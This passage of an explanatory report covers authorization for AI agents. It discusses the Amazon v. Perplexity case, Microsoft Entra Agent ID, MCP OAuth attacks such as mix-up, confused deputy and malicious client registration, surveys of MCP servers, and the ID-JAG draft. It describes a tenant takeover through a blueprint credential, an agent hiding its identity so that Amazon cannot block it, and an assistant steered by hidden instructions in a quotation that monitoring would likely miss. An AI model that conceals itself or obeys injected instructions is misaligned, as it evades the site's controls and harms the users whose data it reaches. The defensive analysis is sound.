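All of this assumes that the service is willing to deal with agents. Amazon was not, and it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next. It works in the user's own browser and, if the user has signed in, in the user's Amazon account, which in technical terms is impersonation.

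Amazon (2025) complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, in a letter on 31 October 2025. It said Perplexity had earlier agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store unless the companies reached terms, but was now sending them into customers' accounts without telling Amazon. Amazon sued in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", as Customer Experience Dive reported, and that this right includes using an assistant to act for you.

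Much of the dispute was about the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers use to describe themselves to websites. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in that string. Doing so would have let Amazon distinguish the agent from the customer and therefore block it.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept sending messages through Facebook, with its users' agreement, after Facebook had told it to stop. Chesney likewise treated the user's consent as insufficient when the platform had refused access,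 finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Smith (2026), writing for a panel of three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers also did not communicate directly with Amazon's, so the user accessed the store with the tool's help. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity, which Congress probably did not intend.

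The panel decided who accessed the store but not whether that access was authorized, so its ruling does not establish that a user's consent is enough. The panel limited its conclusion to the facts before it, left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. *Power Ventures* also still stands, because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

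Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and that the decision weakened their ability to do so. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September.

Amazon then amended its complaint on 21 September to rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That could matter because Smith left open whether different facts might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself counts as accessing Amazon. The case is now back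 in the lower court, where Amazon has no injunction against Comet.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that users saw a notice saying an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see people's passwords.

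In the intersection rule, Amazon's refusal belongs to R, the resource's own rules. If a shop admits no agents, R contains nothing an agent may do, even if the user consents. But the shop can apply such a rule only to agents it can recognise, so an honest agent that identifies itself may get less access than one that impersonates its user. South warns that agents operating browsers bypass the controls built into programming interfaces, and that keeping the open web from locking down will require reliable ways to authenticate them. Reliable authentication would let Acme admit the employee's assistant and turn away agents it has reason to distrust, but it would also make it easier for Acme to exclude every agent except its own.

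## Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in the directory where an organisation already keeps its users and applications. The directory is part of Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, which is also the authorization server for Outlook mail. Each customer has a separate directory with its own rules, called a tenant. Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). It is part of Microsoft Agent 365, a paid service for keeping track of agents. Microsoft (2026) reported that more than 50 million agents were registered there by 17 November.

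That number is a poor measure of how many companies chose the product. Agent 365 copies in agents from any platform an administrator connects to it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also gives every new agent an Entra identity with no way to opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. Agent ID is still worth studying because Microsoft runs both the identity provider and the mail service and can make the two work together.

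### Blueprints, agents and the people responsible for them

Suppose the employer builds the purchasing assistant itself and runs one copy for each employee who orders supplies. A developer first creates an agent identity blueprint, a template with the settings that all the copies share. According to Microsoft, the only thing a blueprint can do in the tenant is create and remove agent identities, which are the entries for individual agents. Each agent identity comes from exactly one blueprint.

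When someone adds a blueprint to a tenant, Entra also creates a blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint there. A software company can publish one blueprint to many customers, and each customer then has its own blueprint principal, which it can delete to remove the blueprint from its tenant. The principal seems redundant when the employer wrote the blueprint itself.

An agent can also have a user account, for services that only work with users. Only one agent identity can use the account, and the account cannot sign in without that identity.

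| Object | In the example | Credentials | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The template for all purchasing assistants | Holds them | Lists what its agents need and what they may inherit |
| Blueprint principal | The template's entry in the employer's tenant | None | Holds those an administrator approved for all the agents |
| Agent identity | This employee's assistant | None | Inherits some and may hold others of its own |
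| Agent's user account | An optional account with its own mailbox | None of its own | Much like an employee's, within what the agent identity may use |

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether agents have their own credentials. Its page on blueprints describes each agent as having them, but Microsoft elsewhere defines an agent identity as having none. Compass Security, a Swiss firm, tested Agent ID in May 2026 and could not add credentials to an agent identity.

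An administrator can grant permissions directly to the assistant's agent identity, or the assistant can inherit them. It can inherit a permission only if the blueprint allows that permission to be inherited and an administrator has consented to it on the blueprint principal. Inherited permissions do not appear in the agent identity's own entry, as Compass found, so an administrator who checks only that entry may underestimate what the assistant can do.

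Owners and sponsors are responsible for these objects. An owner has technical control, such as the ability to add credentials to a blueprint. A sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and continued existence, and every agent identity must have one. In the example, the developer might be the owner and the head of purchasing the sponsor. A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot turn it back on, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a running log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This seems sensible, since the head of purchasing may not be able to judge whether a misbehaving assistant has been fixed.

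### Three ways to get a token

An agent identity has no credential, so its blueprint authenticates to Entra and specifies which agent identity it will act as. Entra returns an exchange token, which does not itself give access to any mailbox or file. The agent identity presents this token to Entra in place of a credential when it requests an access token. Microsoft calls this step impersonation, but the service can still identify the agent, unlike when an agent signs in with a user's password.

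The blueprint's own credential can be a secret, a certificate or a managed identity. Microsoft recommends managed identities, which its cloud creates and renews for software running there, so nobody has to store a secret.

The next step depends on whose rights the agent needs. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes the simplest case, an autonomous agent. The agent identity sends the exchange token to Entra, which issues an access token with the agent identity itself as the subject. An administrator must have granted every permission in advance. This flow would suit the nightly check of stock levels.

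For the employee's Outlook mailbox, the assistant needs the on-behalf-of flow, which Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out:

1. The employee signs in to the chat application, which obtains a token with the assistant's blueprint as its audience.
2. The chat application passes the employee's token to the assistant.
3. The blueprint authenticates to Entra and obtains an exchange token for the assistant's agent identity.
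4. The agent identity sends Entra both tokens and asks for access to mail through Graph.
5. Entra checks that the employee's token has the blueprint as its audience, that the exchange token came from the same blueprint, and that it names the agent identity making the request. If so, Entra issues a Graph token with the employee as subject.

Because of the audience check, the assistant cannot use just any token belonging to the employee. If the chat application passed the assistant a token for Graph, Entra would reject the exchange. Entra can also issue a refresh token in this flow, so the assistant may be able to keep reading mail after the employee closes the chat.

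The employee cannot approve the assistant's mail permissions at a consent prompt because agent identities do not support interactive sign-in. An administrator has to approve the permissions in advance through the blueprint. The employee avoids a confusing screen, but the administrator may know nothing about Acme's quotation.

The employee's token also names the blueprint rather than a particular agent. If the purchasing assistant and a travel assistant shared a blueprint, the checks in step 5 would let either use the token, though each would have only its own permissions. The proposal in the previous section to tie consent to a named agent was meant to prevent this. In Entra, the employer can get much the same protection by giving the two assistants separate blueprints.

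Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* requires one more exchange for an agent with its own user account. The agent identity uses its exchange token to obtain a second one, then sends both to Entra with the name of the user account. Entra issues an access token with that account as the subject. The assistant could use this flow to read its own mailbox, perhaps one where Acme sends all its quotations.

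But the quotation in the example is in the employee's mailbox. The assistant's own account could not open it unless someone forwarded the message or shared the mailbox. In the autonomous flow, the assistant would need a mail permission that does not depend on any user, which could expose other employees' mail. The on-behalf-of flow limits the assistant to mail the employee can already read.

### What Graph receives

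The access token that reaches Graph identifies both the employee and the assistant. Microsoft uses its own claims (individual fields in a token) instead of the standard actor field in the earlier example.

| Claim | Content when the assistant reads the quotation |
|---|---|
| aud | Microsoft Graph |
| tid | The employer's tenant |
| oid | The employee |
| azp | The assistant's agent identity |
| xms_act_fct | What kind of entity is acting |
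| xms_sub_fct | What kind of entity the subject is |

Microsoft expects a resource server such as Graph to run the usual token checks and then look at the claims about agents. The server should also determine whether the token carries a user's delegated permissions or an application's own, and whether the request stays within the tenant. Graph can then apply the employee's rights to the mailbox, as it would for any application acting for a user.

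The employer can use the same claims in services it writes itself. Microsoft provides a function that programs can call to check whether a token belongs to an agent and which blueprint the agent came from. A document system could use it to enforce a rule such as "agents may not edit files marked final" while still letting employees edit them.

### Rules for agents

Conditional Access is Entra's system for deciding when to issue a token. An administrator might require employees to use a company laptop or block sign-ins from certain countries. Microsoft has extended it to agents, so a policy can now target one agent identity or every agent made from a blueprint.

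The policies that apply depend on the token's subject, which could easily catch an administrator out.

| Flow | Subject | Policies that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent identity | Those for agents |
| On behalf of the employee | The employee | Those for the employee |
| With the agent's own user account | The user account | Those for agents |

A policy that blocks high-risk agents would therefore not stop the assistant from reading the employee's mail. EntraDiff records that Microsoft clarified this in its documentation, and also clarified that policies for "all users" don't cover agents' user accounts. However, Entra evaluates Conditional Access again when the assistant exchanges the employee's token, so an administrator can restrict which services agents may access on a user's behalf.

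Basing access decisions on the employee an agent acts for makes some sense, because the employee's device and location matter. It helps less when the employer distrusts the agent but not the employee. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft announced controls for agents on employees' own computers that restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's access.

Entra also looks for suspicious behaviour. Microsoft's examples are an agent that opens unfamiliar resources and one that makes many sign-in attempts. Such signals could expose a stolen credential, but Entra would probably miss an assistant that follows instructions in the small print of Acme's quotation, because the assistant would be reading the usual mailbox at the usual time.

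Entra blocks agents from holding some roles and permissions. An agent cannot become a Global Administrator, who controls the whole tenant, though an administrator can give it custom roles. Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity and found that Entra blocked 97 of them. Most of the other 944 may be harmless, but Compass found several that gave an agent powers similar to those of the blocked ones, so the block list did not cover every route to those powers when Compass tested it.

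Other rules are meant to stop agents from staying active once they are no longer needed. An administrator can grant access for a limited period through an access package, a bundle of permissions with an expiry date. If a sponsor leaves, a workflow can transfer the sponsor role to someone else. A newer inactivity policy warns the owners after 60 days without use, disables the agent identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Another preview feature lets an administrator require sponsors to confirm periodically that they still need an agent.

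### Permissions for a single task

Under all of these rules, the assistant has the same mail permission whether it has one quotation to read or nothing to do. On 19 October, Microsoft announced a more ambitious feature, dynamic permissions. An agent would start with little or no authority and receive permissions limited to an approved task and its duration. The employee's assistant, for example, could have access to mail while it prepares the order and lose it afterwards.

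Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, tried the part of the feature available in the administrators' portal by 17 November. It could look for excess permissions in supported business applications and offer to remove them. It also let administrators name pairs of roles that no single identity may hold so that, for example, an agent that creates invoices could not also approve payments. But it did not support many types of resource, and some applications returned only "Unable to check". Bradley concluded that few organisations would adopt the feature in this state.

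The portal therefore does not yet demonstrate the full process Microsoft described. Finding an agent with unnecessary permissions is useful, but it is much easier than working out which permissions a new task needs.

Many of the newer controls were previews in early December 2026, which customers can test but whose behaviour may still change.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Blueprints, agent identities and their token flows | Generally available since May |
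| Conditional Access and risk-based blocking for agents | In the general release, with extra licences for some features |
| Access packages and sponsor workflows | In the general release |
| Inactivity policy and periodic reconfirmation | Preview |
| Dynamic permissions | Preview |
| Dynamic agent risk, a continuously updated assessment of each agent | Preview, announced at Ignite |
| Temporary activation of powerful roles for agents | Preview, announced at Ignite |
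| Conditional Access policy plans, with templates for agents | Preview, announced at Ignite |
| Entra identities for agents on other companies' platforms | Preview, with the rollout due to finish in December |

Microsoft (2026) described the temporary roles and policy plans in a separate Ignite post. A policy plan lets an administrator define shared conditions once and add individual rules to them, instead of repeating the conditions in several policies.

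The cost may also limit who uses these controls. Users need a licence for Agent 365 or for Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Agent 365. A user's licence covers any agents acting for that user. Conditional Access and risk detection require further Entra licences or a larger package that includes them.

### One credential behind many agents

Because the blueprint holds the credentials, the employer can run a thousand copies of the assistant and protect only one set of credentials. If it suspects those credentials have been stolen, it can disable the blueprint, and none of the copies will be able to authenticate.

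Under the same arrangement, anyone who steals a blueprint credential may be able to act as every agent made from that blueprint, which was the most important point in Compass's analysis. The harm depends on the token flow. An autonomous agent needs no user, so the stolen credential is enough to obtain its access tokens. In the on-behalf-of flow, the thief would also need a token from the employee, so the stolen credential alone would not give access to the employee's mailbox. This is a good reason to follow Compass's advice to use delegated permissions where possible.

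An attacker may be able to add a new credential instead of stealing the existing one. Compass ran about 460 tests to find out which roles and permissions allow changes to agents and blueprints, and 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners and two administrator roles could make every change Compass tried on a blueprint, including adding a credential. In one demonstration, Compass started with a blueprint owner's account, took over an agent that held a powerful permission, and used it to gain control of the whole tenant. The employer should therefore protect a blueprint owner's account as carefully as it would protect the most powerful agent under that blueprint.

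The risk is harder to manage when another company supplies the blueprint, because the credential stays in the supplier's tenant, where the employer cannot inspect or replace it. Compass also found that a blueprint principal could always create new agent identities, even when the permissions an administrator had approved did not list that one. The new agents could inherit permissions that the administrator had approved for the earlier ones. A fraudster could offer a useful-looking agent, persuade an administrator to consent once, and later create more agents in the victim's tenant.

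Compass spent roughly two weeks on the research and did not test Conditional Access, which might have stopped some of the attacks. But its finding about the blueprint's credential depends little on the details of the tests, because it follows directly from Microsoft's documented design.

Microsoft does not appear to have replied to Compass publicly. Its documentation warns against using client secrets in production and recommends managed identities, which leave no stored secret to steal but do not stop an owner from adding a new credential. The temporary roles announced at Ignite could reduce how long an agent holds dangerous powers. But the credential remains on the blueprint, where Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, still saw the main risk in November. Bertram recommends a separate blueprint for each trust boundary. For instance, the purchasing assistant should not share one with an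 agent that runs the payroll.

Previously, only administrators and people with the Agent ID Developer role could create blueprints. From 4 November, Microsoft let ordinary users create them too, unless an administrator had turned the setting off (Topedia Blog, *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra*, 2026). The rollout was due to finish by the end of the month.

A new blueprint gives its creator no access to the company's data, because an administrator still has to approve important permissions. The change lets employees experiment without waiting for the IT department. The risk is that an experiment becomes a working tool and an administrator gives it broad permissions without checking who owns the blueprint. An employer that can't keep track of who owns its blueprints and what permissions they have should probably turn the setting off.

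### Outside the employer's tenant

An Entra agent identity cannot access resources outside its own tenant, so the assistant still needs its separate registration and grant at Google to read the budget sheet. Disabling the agent identity in Entra would not cancel a Google token the assistant already held.

Some outside services accept Entra tokens. Once a software company registers its service with Entra and a customer adds the service to its tenant, Entra can issue tokens with that service as the audience. Compass notes that agent identities can hold roles in such third-party services.

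Workload identity federation is another option. An administrator configures an outside platform to trust a particular issuer, and a program exchanges its token from that issuer for one of the platform's own. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud both support this with Entra. However, Google Cloud is Google's hosting business, and trusting Entra there does not give a program the employee's rights in Drive. Someone would still have to share the budget sheet with the identity the program receives, and Google would then treat the program as acting on its own behalf, not the employee's.

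Acme could register its shop with Entra too. It would then receive tokens that identify the employer's tenant, the assistant and the employee, far more than an ordinary shop login provides. But Acme would still have to match the tenant to a customer account and decide what that customer's agents may buy, and the token would not include the $500 limit. A supplier whose customers all use Microsoft might find this worthwhile, but a small shop would probably prefer to keep its password form.

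Microsoft announced at Ignite that agents from Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and others now receive Entra identities. An employer can therefore list an agent built on Google's platform in its own Entra directory and apply Microsoft's rules to it there, but the announcement does not mean that Google's services accept the agent's Entra identity.

An administrator connects each supported platform to Agent 365 once. Agent 365 then imports the platform's agents, which receive Entra identities without code changes. The available controls vary by platform. If a connection supports federation, Agent 365 uses it instead of a stored secret.

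Other agents take more work. Someone has to create a blueprint and an agent identity, and the agent has to support OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. Its developer can then run a sidecar, a small helper program that obtains Entra tokens for the agent, or the blueprint can use a token from the agent's home platform as its credential. An agent hosted at Amazon could use either method to read the employee's Outlook mail, but it would still need an administrator's approval and a token from the employee.

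AWS and Google Cloud provide agent identities differently from Microsoft. AWS gives agents workload identities through its AgentCore service, which also has a vault for tokens from other companies. The assistant could store its Google token safely there, but Google would still not recognise its AWS identity. Google Cloud can give the agents it hosts SPIFFE-format identities, which administrators use in Google Cloud's access rules. Each identity has its own certificate, so, unlike Microsoft's, it does not depend on a credential shared through a template.

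Okta is an independent identity provider with no mail or document service of its own. Customers can register agents in the same directory as their employees and assign a person to be responsible for each one. An employer that signs its staff in to both Microsoft and Google through Okta might prefer to manage the assistant there too. Registration with Okta still would not give the assistant access to the budget sheet unless Google agreed to act on Okta's record. Okta has proposed a protocol called Cross App Access for such agreements.

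## Carrying an access decision from one vendor to another

When Microsoft issues a token for reading Acme's quotation, it has already checked the employee, the assistant and the employer's rules. By default, Google can't rely on those checks for the budget sheet. Doing so would save a lot of trouble, but it would be unsafe because an ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. If vendors accepted each other's tokens, any vendor could use the token it received from the assistant at all the others.

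Google also couldn't make sense of the token. It identifies the employee by a number from Microsoft's directory, which Google has never seen, and a permission called Mail.ReadWrite has no meaning in Google Drive. Before Google can act on a decision that another company made, the two have to agree on three things:

1. An issuer to trust. Google needs to know whose signature to accept and for which users. The employer's identity provider should be able to vouch for the employer's staff but not for anyone else's.
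2. A way to match users. Google has to work out which of its accounts belongs to the person the issuer names.
3. A meaning for each scope. Both sides have to understand "read spreadsheets" in the same way, which is harder than it sounds because services divide up permissions differently.

Matching users between vendors can also be difficult. Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira, explains that another company's identity provider may identify a user by an internal ID, an email address, an ID that is unique only within one customer's tenant, or an older SAML identifier. Matching the wrong user would open the wrong person's files. Even email addresses aren't completely reliable, since a company can give a former employee's address to someone new.

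An agent can avoid most of this by requesting access from each vendor separately, and MCP standardises how it makes those requests. A newer mechanism, the ID-JAG, lets one company accept an access decision made by another.

### Asking an unfamiliar server for access

The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, applies OAuth 2.1 to agents, with the MCP client as the OAuth client and the MCP server as the resource server. Its latest revision is dated 28 July 2026. Authorization is optional in MCP, but a remote server that supports it should follow these rules. Suppose the assistant wants to read the budget sheet through an MCP server for spreadsheets and has no token for it:

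1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The server refuses, and its reply contains the address of a document about the server and, ideally, the scopes the request needs.
2. The document lists the authorization servers that issue tokens for this MCP server. The assistant chooses one and fetches that server's own description.
3. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID.
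4. It opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, naming the MCP server it wants to use.
5. The employee agrees, and the browser returns with a temporary code and, in most cases, the authorization server's name.
6. The assistant checks the name and exchanges the code for a token.
7. It repeats its first request, this time with the token.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six authorization changes in the July revision and notes that all come from long-established OAuth practice. Most of the rules seem fussy to readers who don't know which attacks they prevent.

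In step 2, a fraudster could publish a document that claims to describe Google's authorization server but contains the fraudster's own sign-in address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to compare the issuer named in the document with the issuer whose address it used to find the document, and to discard the document if they differ. The client must also keep separate credentials for each authorization server, so that it doesn't send one server's credentials to another. These checks don't show whether the MCP server can be trusted, because a malicious server can correctly list an authorization server that its owner controls.

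Client registration in step 3 is supposed to stop one program from posing as another. The specification allows three methods: Client ID Metadata Documents, registration in advance, and dynamic client registration, in which a program sends its description to the authorization server and immediately receives a client ID. With dynamic registration, an attacker can register a program called "Purchasing assistant" with a return address the attacker controls. If the employee approves it, the code goes to the attacker. The July revision deprecates dynamic registration and keeps it only for older authorization servers.

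A metadata document makes the attack harder because the attacker would have to change a document on the real developer's website. It protects programs on the employee's computer less well, because they often receive the code at a local address that another program on that computer could use. The current draft of the Model Context Protocol's security rules therefore requires authorization servers to show the user the host name of the return address, and recommends an extra warning if the address is local.

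An attacker might also steal a code on its way back to the assistant. OAuth 2.1 defends against this by requiring a random secret, known as PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). MCP clients must refuse to continue if the authorization server's description doesn't show that it supports PKCE.

PKCE does not stop a mix-up attack, though. Suppose the assistant also uses a currency converter whose authorization server belongs to a fraudster. When the employee connects the converter, the fraudster's server redirects the browser to Google's sign-in page. The employee approves, perhaps without noticing the change, and Google returns a code. The assistant has recorded that it is connecting to the converter, so it sends both the code and the PKCE secret to the fraudster, who can use them to get a token from Google.

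Issuer validation, defined in RFC 9207, can prevent this. Before opening the browser, the assistant records which authorization server it expects to answer. If the response names Google instead of the converter's server, the assistant must not send the code anywhere. Dissanayaka considers this the main change in the July revision, because earlier versions only encouraged the check. Authorization servers should include their name in the response but don't have to, so the check can still fail. If Google left its name out and the fraudster's server had not advertised that it would include one, the assistant would continue. The specification's editors expect to require the name in a later revision.

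A malicious MCP server could also try to reuse the tokens it receives. If the employer's own authorization server issues tokens for both the spreadsheet server and a supplier database, anyone who controls the spreadsheet server could present the employee's token to the database. To prevent this, the assistant follows RFC 8707 and names the server it wants to use in its requests for both the authorization code and the token. The authorization server writes that name into the token's audience field, and every MCP server must reject tokens meant for another server. The assistant must send the name even to authorization servers that ignore it, but the protection depends on the authorization server supporting RFC 8707.

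For the same reason, an MCP server must not forward the assistant's token to anyone else. If the spreadsheet server needs to call Google, it must obtain its own token from Google. This can make the server a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on an attacker's behalf. The server may use one client ID at Google for everybody's agents, and Google may skip the consent prompt if the employee has already approved that ID. An attacker could then register a program with the spreadsheet server, send the employee a link and receive a code without the employee ever agreeing to that program. The draft security rules require such a server to ask the employee about each newly registered program before sending the browser to Google.

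The last rule limits the damage from a stolen or misused token. The assistant should request only the scopes listed in the server's first refusal. If it later tries to edit the sheet with a read-only token, the server refuses again and lists the missing scopes, and the assistant can ask for a new token. But if the first refusal lists no scopes, the assistant requests every scope the server advertises. Each later request also includes the earlier scopes, so the assistant's rights tend to grow over time. A misled assistant can also trigger a request. If the small print in Acme's quotation leads it to try to change the budget, the employee will see a consent screen for edit access mid-task, when it may look routine.

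### How deployed servers compare with the rules

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used static tokens or API keys. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and confirmed the live servers by starting an MCP session with each candidate.

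Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the first figure is less alarming than it looks. But one belonged to a company that had put its customer database online by mistake. Anyone who connected could retrieve more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw and found at least one in every server. On 114 of them, anyone could register a program with any return address, which allows the attack with the fake "Purchasing assistant". On 81, a client could skip PKCE or use a weaker form of it, and 72 didn't show users where the code would go. An attacker could also combine flaws. One server, which let agents edit documents and projects, accepted a false return address and didn't require PKCE, so an attacker could take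 over an account if its owner clicked a prepared link and approved the request.

The 119 servers are not a representative sample of MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with dynamic registration, because they couldn't automate the alternative, and had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls. They also published before the July revision. Every tested server had a flaw, which shows how badly dynamic registration can go wrong, but not how many MCP servers are unsafe today.

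Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, and Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, conducted smaller surveys.

| Survey | Sample | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers, 119 of them tested for flaws | 30.45% used OAuth, and all 119 had a flaw | All 119 allowed dynamic registration |
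| Padilla | 414 servers audited in July 2026 | 91.8% had no OAuth | Servers with API keys or static tokens count as having no OAuth |
| Sohail | 76 reachable servers | 53 of 56 on one hosting platform required authentication, against 10 of 20 elsewhere | Small sample, measured in June 2025 |

By the same definition, about 70% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no OAuth. Padilla's figure may be higher because of a different way of finding servers. Padilla also reports that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, and takes this as a sign that developers deploy them without a security review. It could equally mean that many were short experiments that no company relied on.

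Sohail's result is probably the most useful for an employer. The Smithery platform handles sign-in for all the servers it hosts, so developers don't have to set it up themselves. Sohail warns that more careful developers may simply prefer Smithery, but a secure default still seems more reliable than each developer's diligence. One drawback is that a scanner can't read the tool descriptions on a server that requires authentication, so a company can't check them for hidden instructions until it has access.

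### The ID-JAG, message by message

Under MCP's ordinary procedure, the employee has to approve each server separately. With an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), the employer's identity provider decides instead. An ID-JAG is a short-lived signed statement from that provider, which an application exchanges for an access token at another vendor. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF working draft last revised in May, defines it.

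Cross App Access is the overall arrangement, in which an identity provider that two applications already trust for sign-in also controls access between them. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that has been stable since 18 June 2026, uses the same arrangement for MCP servers. All three names refer to the same exchange of messages.

Suppose the employer signs its staff in to both the chat application and Google through Okta, and suppose Google accepts ID-JAGs for spreadsheets. The assistant would reach the budget sheet like this:

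1. Sign-in. The employee signs in to the chat application through Okta. Okta gives the application an ID token, a signed statement of who has signed in. Only the application may rely on this token, so it would be no use to Google.
2. Token exchange. The application sends the ID token back to Okta and asks for an ID-JAG. It names Google's authorization server as the audience, Google Sheets as the resource and read-only access as the scope.
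3. The signed assertion. Okta checks that it issued the ID token to this same application. It then applies the administrator's rules for this application, employee, service and scope, and either refuses, reduces the request or issues the ID-JAG as requested.
4. Presentation. The application sends the ID-JAG to Google's authorization server and authenticates with the credentials it has registered there.
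5. Google's own token. Google checks the ID-JAG, finds the employee's account, applies its own rules and issues an ordinary Google access token.
6. Use. The assistant presents that token to Google Sheets, which checks it as usual and needs no relationship with Okta.

With readable names in place of the real identifiers, the ID-JAG might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "employer-okta",
  "sub": "employee-1207",
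  "email": "employee@employer.example",
  "aud": "google-authorization-server",
  "client_id": "office-chat",
  "resource": "google-sheets",
  "scope": "spreadsheets.readonly",
  "jti": "9c41e7",
  "iat": 1796306400,
  "exp": 1796306700
}
```

Okta issued this ID-JAG at 2 p.m. (iat), and it expires five minutes later (exp). The jti field uniquely identifies it. The email address is optional but helps Google find the right account. The audience is Google's authorization server, so Google Sheets would reject the ID-JAG if the assistant presented it directly.

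The client ID in the ID-JAG must be the one the application uses at Google, so Okta needs a record of it unless the application uses a Client ID Metadata Document with both companies. Google must confirm that the application presenting the ID-JAG is the one identified in it, so someone who steals the ID-JAG can't use it without the application's credentials.

In the draft's example, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes but the access token obtained with it lasts a day. The receiving vendor should not also issue a refresh token, so the application normally has to return to Okta when the access token expires. Okta can then refuse if the employee has left or the administrator has changed the rules. Until it expires, the access token keeps working unless Google withdraws it.

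This procedure avoids several of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found, because Google never sends a code through the employee's browser, where an attacker could redirect it. But Google would have to check each ID-JAG properly, and Okta's keys and rules would become a more valuable target, since they would control access at many vendors.

The ID-JAG is weaker on agent identity because, in this example, it names the employee and the chat application but not the purchasing assistant. The draft has an optional actor field, but Parecki and colleagues leave future extensions to define how an identity provider should check the actor and whether to include it. Until then, an employer that wants Google to tell its agents apart could register each one as a separate client.

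### Is the identity provider in charge?

In the example, Okta would make only some of the access decisions, although Model Context Protocol's announcement of Enterprise-Managed Authorization describes the identity provider as the "authoritative decision-maker" for access to MCP servers. The claim is attractive because, if it held, an administrator could set one rule at Okta and expect every vendor to follow it.

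| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the application may connect to Google for this employee | Okta, under the administrator's rules |
| The widest scope the application may have | Okta, though Google can narrow it |
| Which Google account belongs to the employee | Google, using the details Okta sends |
| What the access token allows and how long it lasts | Google's authorization server |
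| Whether a particular call may open a particular file | Google Sheets |

If a colleague stops sharing the budget sheet with the employee, Okta will still issue the ID-JAG, but Google will refuse to open the file. In the intersection rule, the administrator now supplies the grant (G) in place of the employee, and Okta enforces part of the employer's policy (P) before any token exists. Google still checks the employee's own rights (U) and the resource's rules (R).

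The draft has moved towards this more modest view. In the March revision, Parecki and colleagues wrote that the receiving server "delegates user authorization authority" to the identity provider. In the May revision, the ID-JAG is one input to the receiving server's decision, and that server keeps control over its own tokens. Atlassian, which has built the receiving side, likewise describes the identity provider's approval as permission for Atlassian to consider the request. Atlassian still decides whether the user is valid and whether to narrow the scopes.

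An employee can often connect two applications through an ordinary OAuth consent screen, and Parecki and colleagues point out that the identity provider doesn't see such connections. If Okta refuses an ID-JAG for the chat application but Google still lets employees approve access themselves, they can bypass the refusal. To prevent this, the administrator would also have to turn off individual consent in Google's settings.

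The promised central audit trail has a similar limit. Okta can record that it allowed the chat application to connect to Google on Thursday afternoon, but not which spreadsheets the assistant then opened. The identity provider controls which connections are allowed, provided the vendors close the other routes, while each vendor controls what can be done over those connections.

### Consent by an administrator

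With an ID-JAG, the employee never sees a consent screen at the second vendor. The main argument for this is consent fatigue. South expects users who face too many requests to approve them by reflex. The files usually belong to the employer, so an administrator who compares the servers carefully once may well protect the files better than many employees clicking through the same screen.

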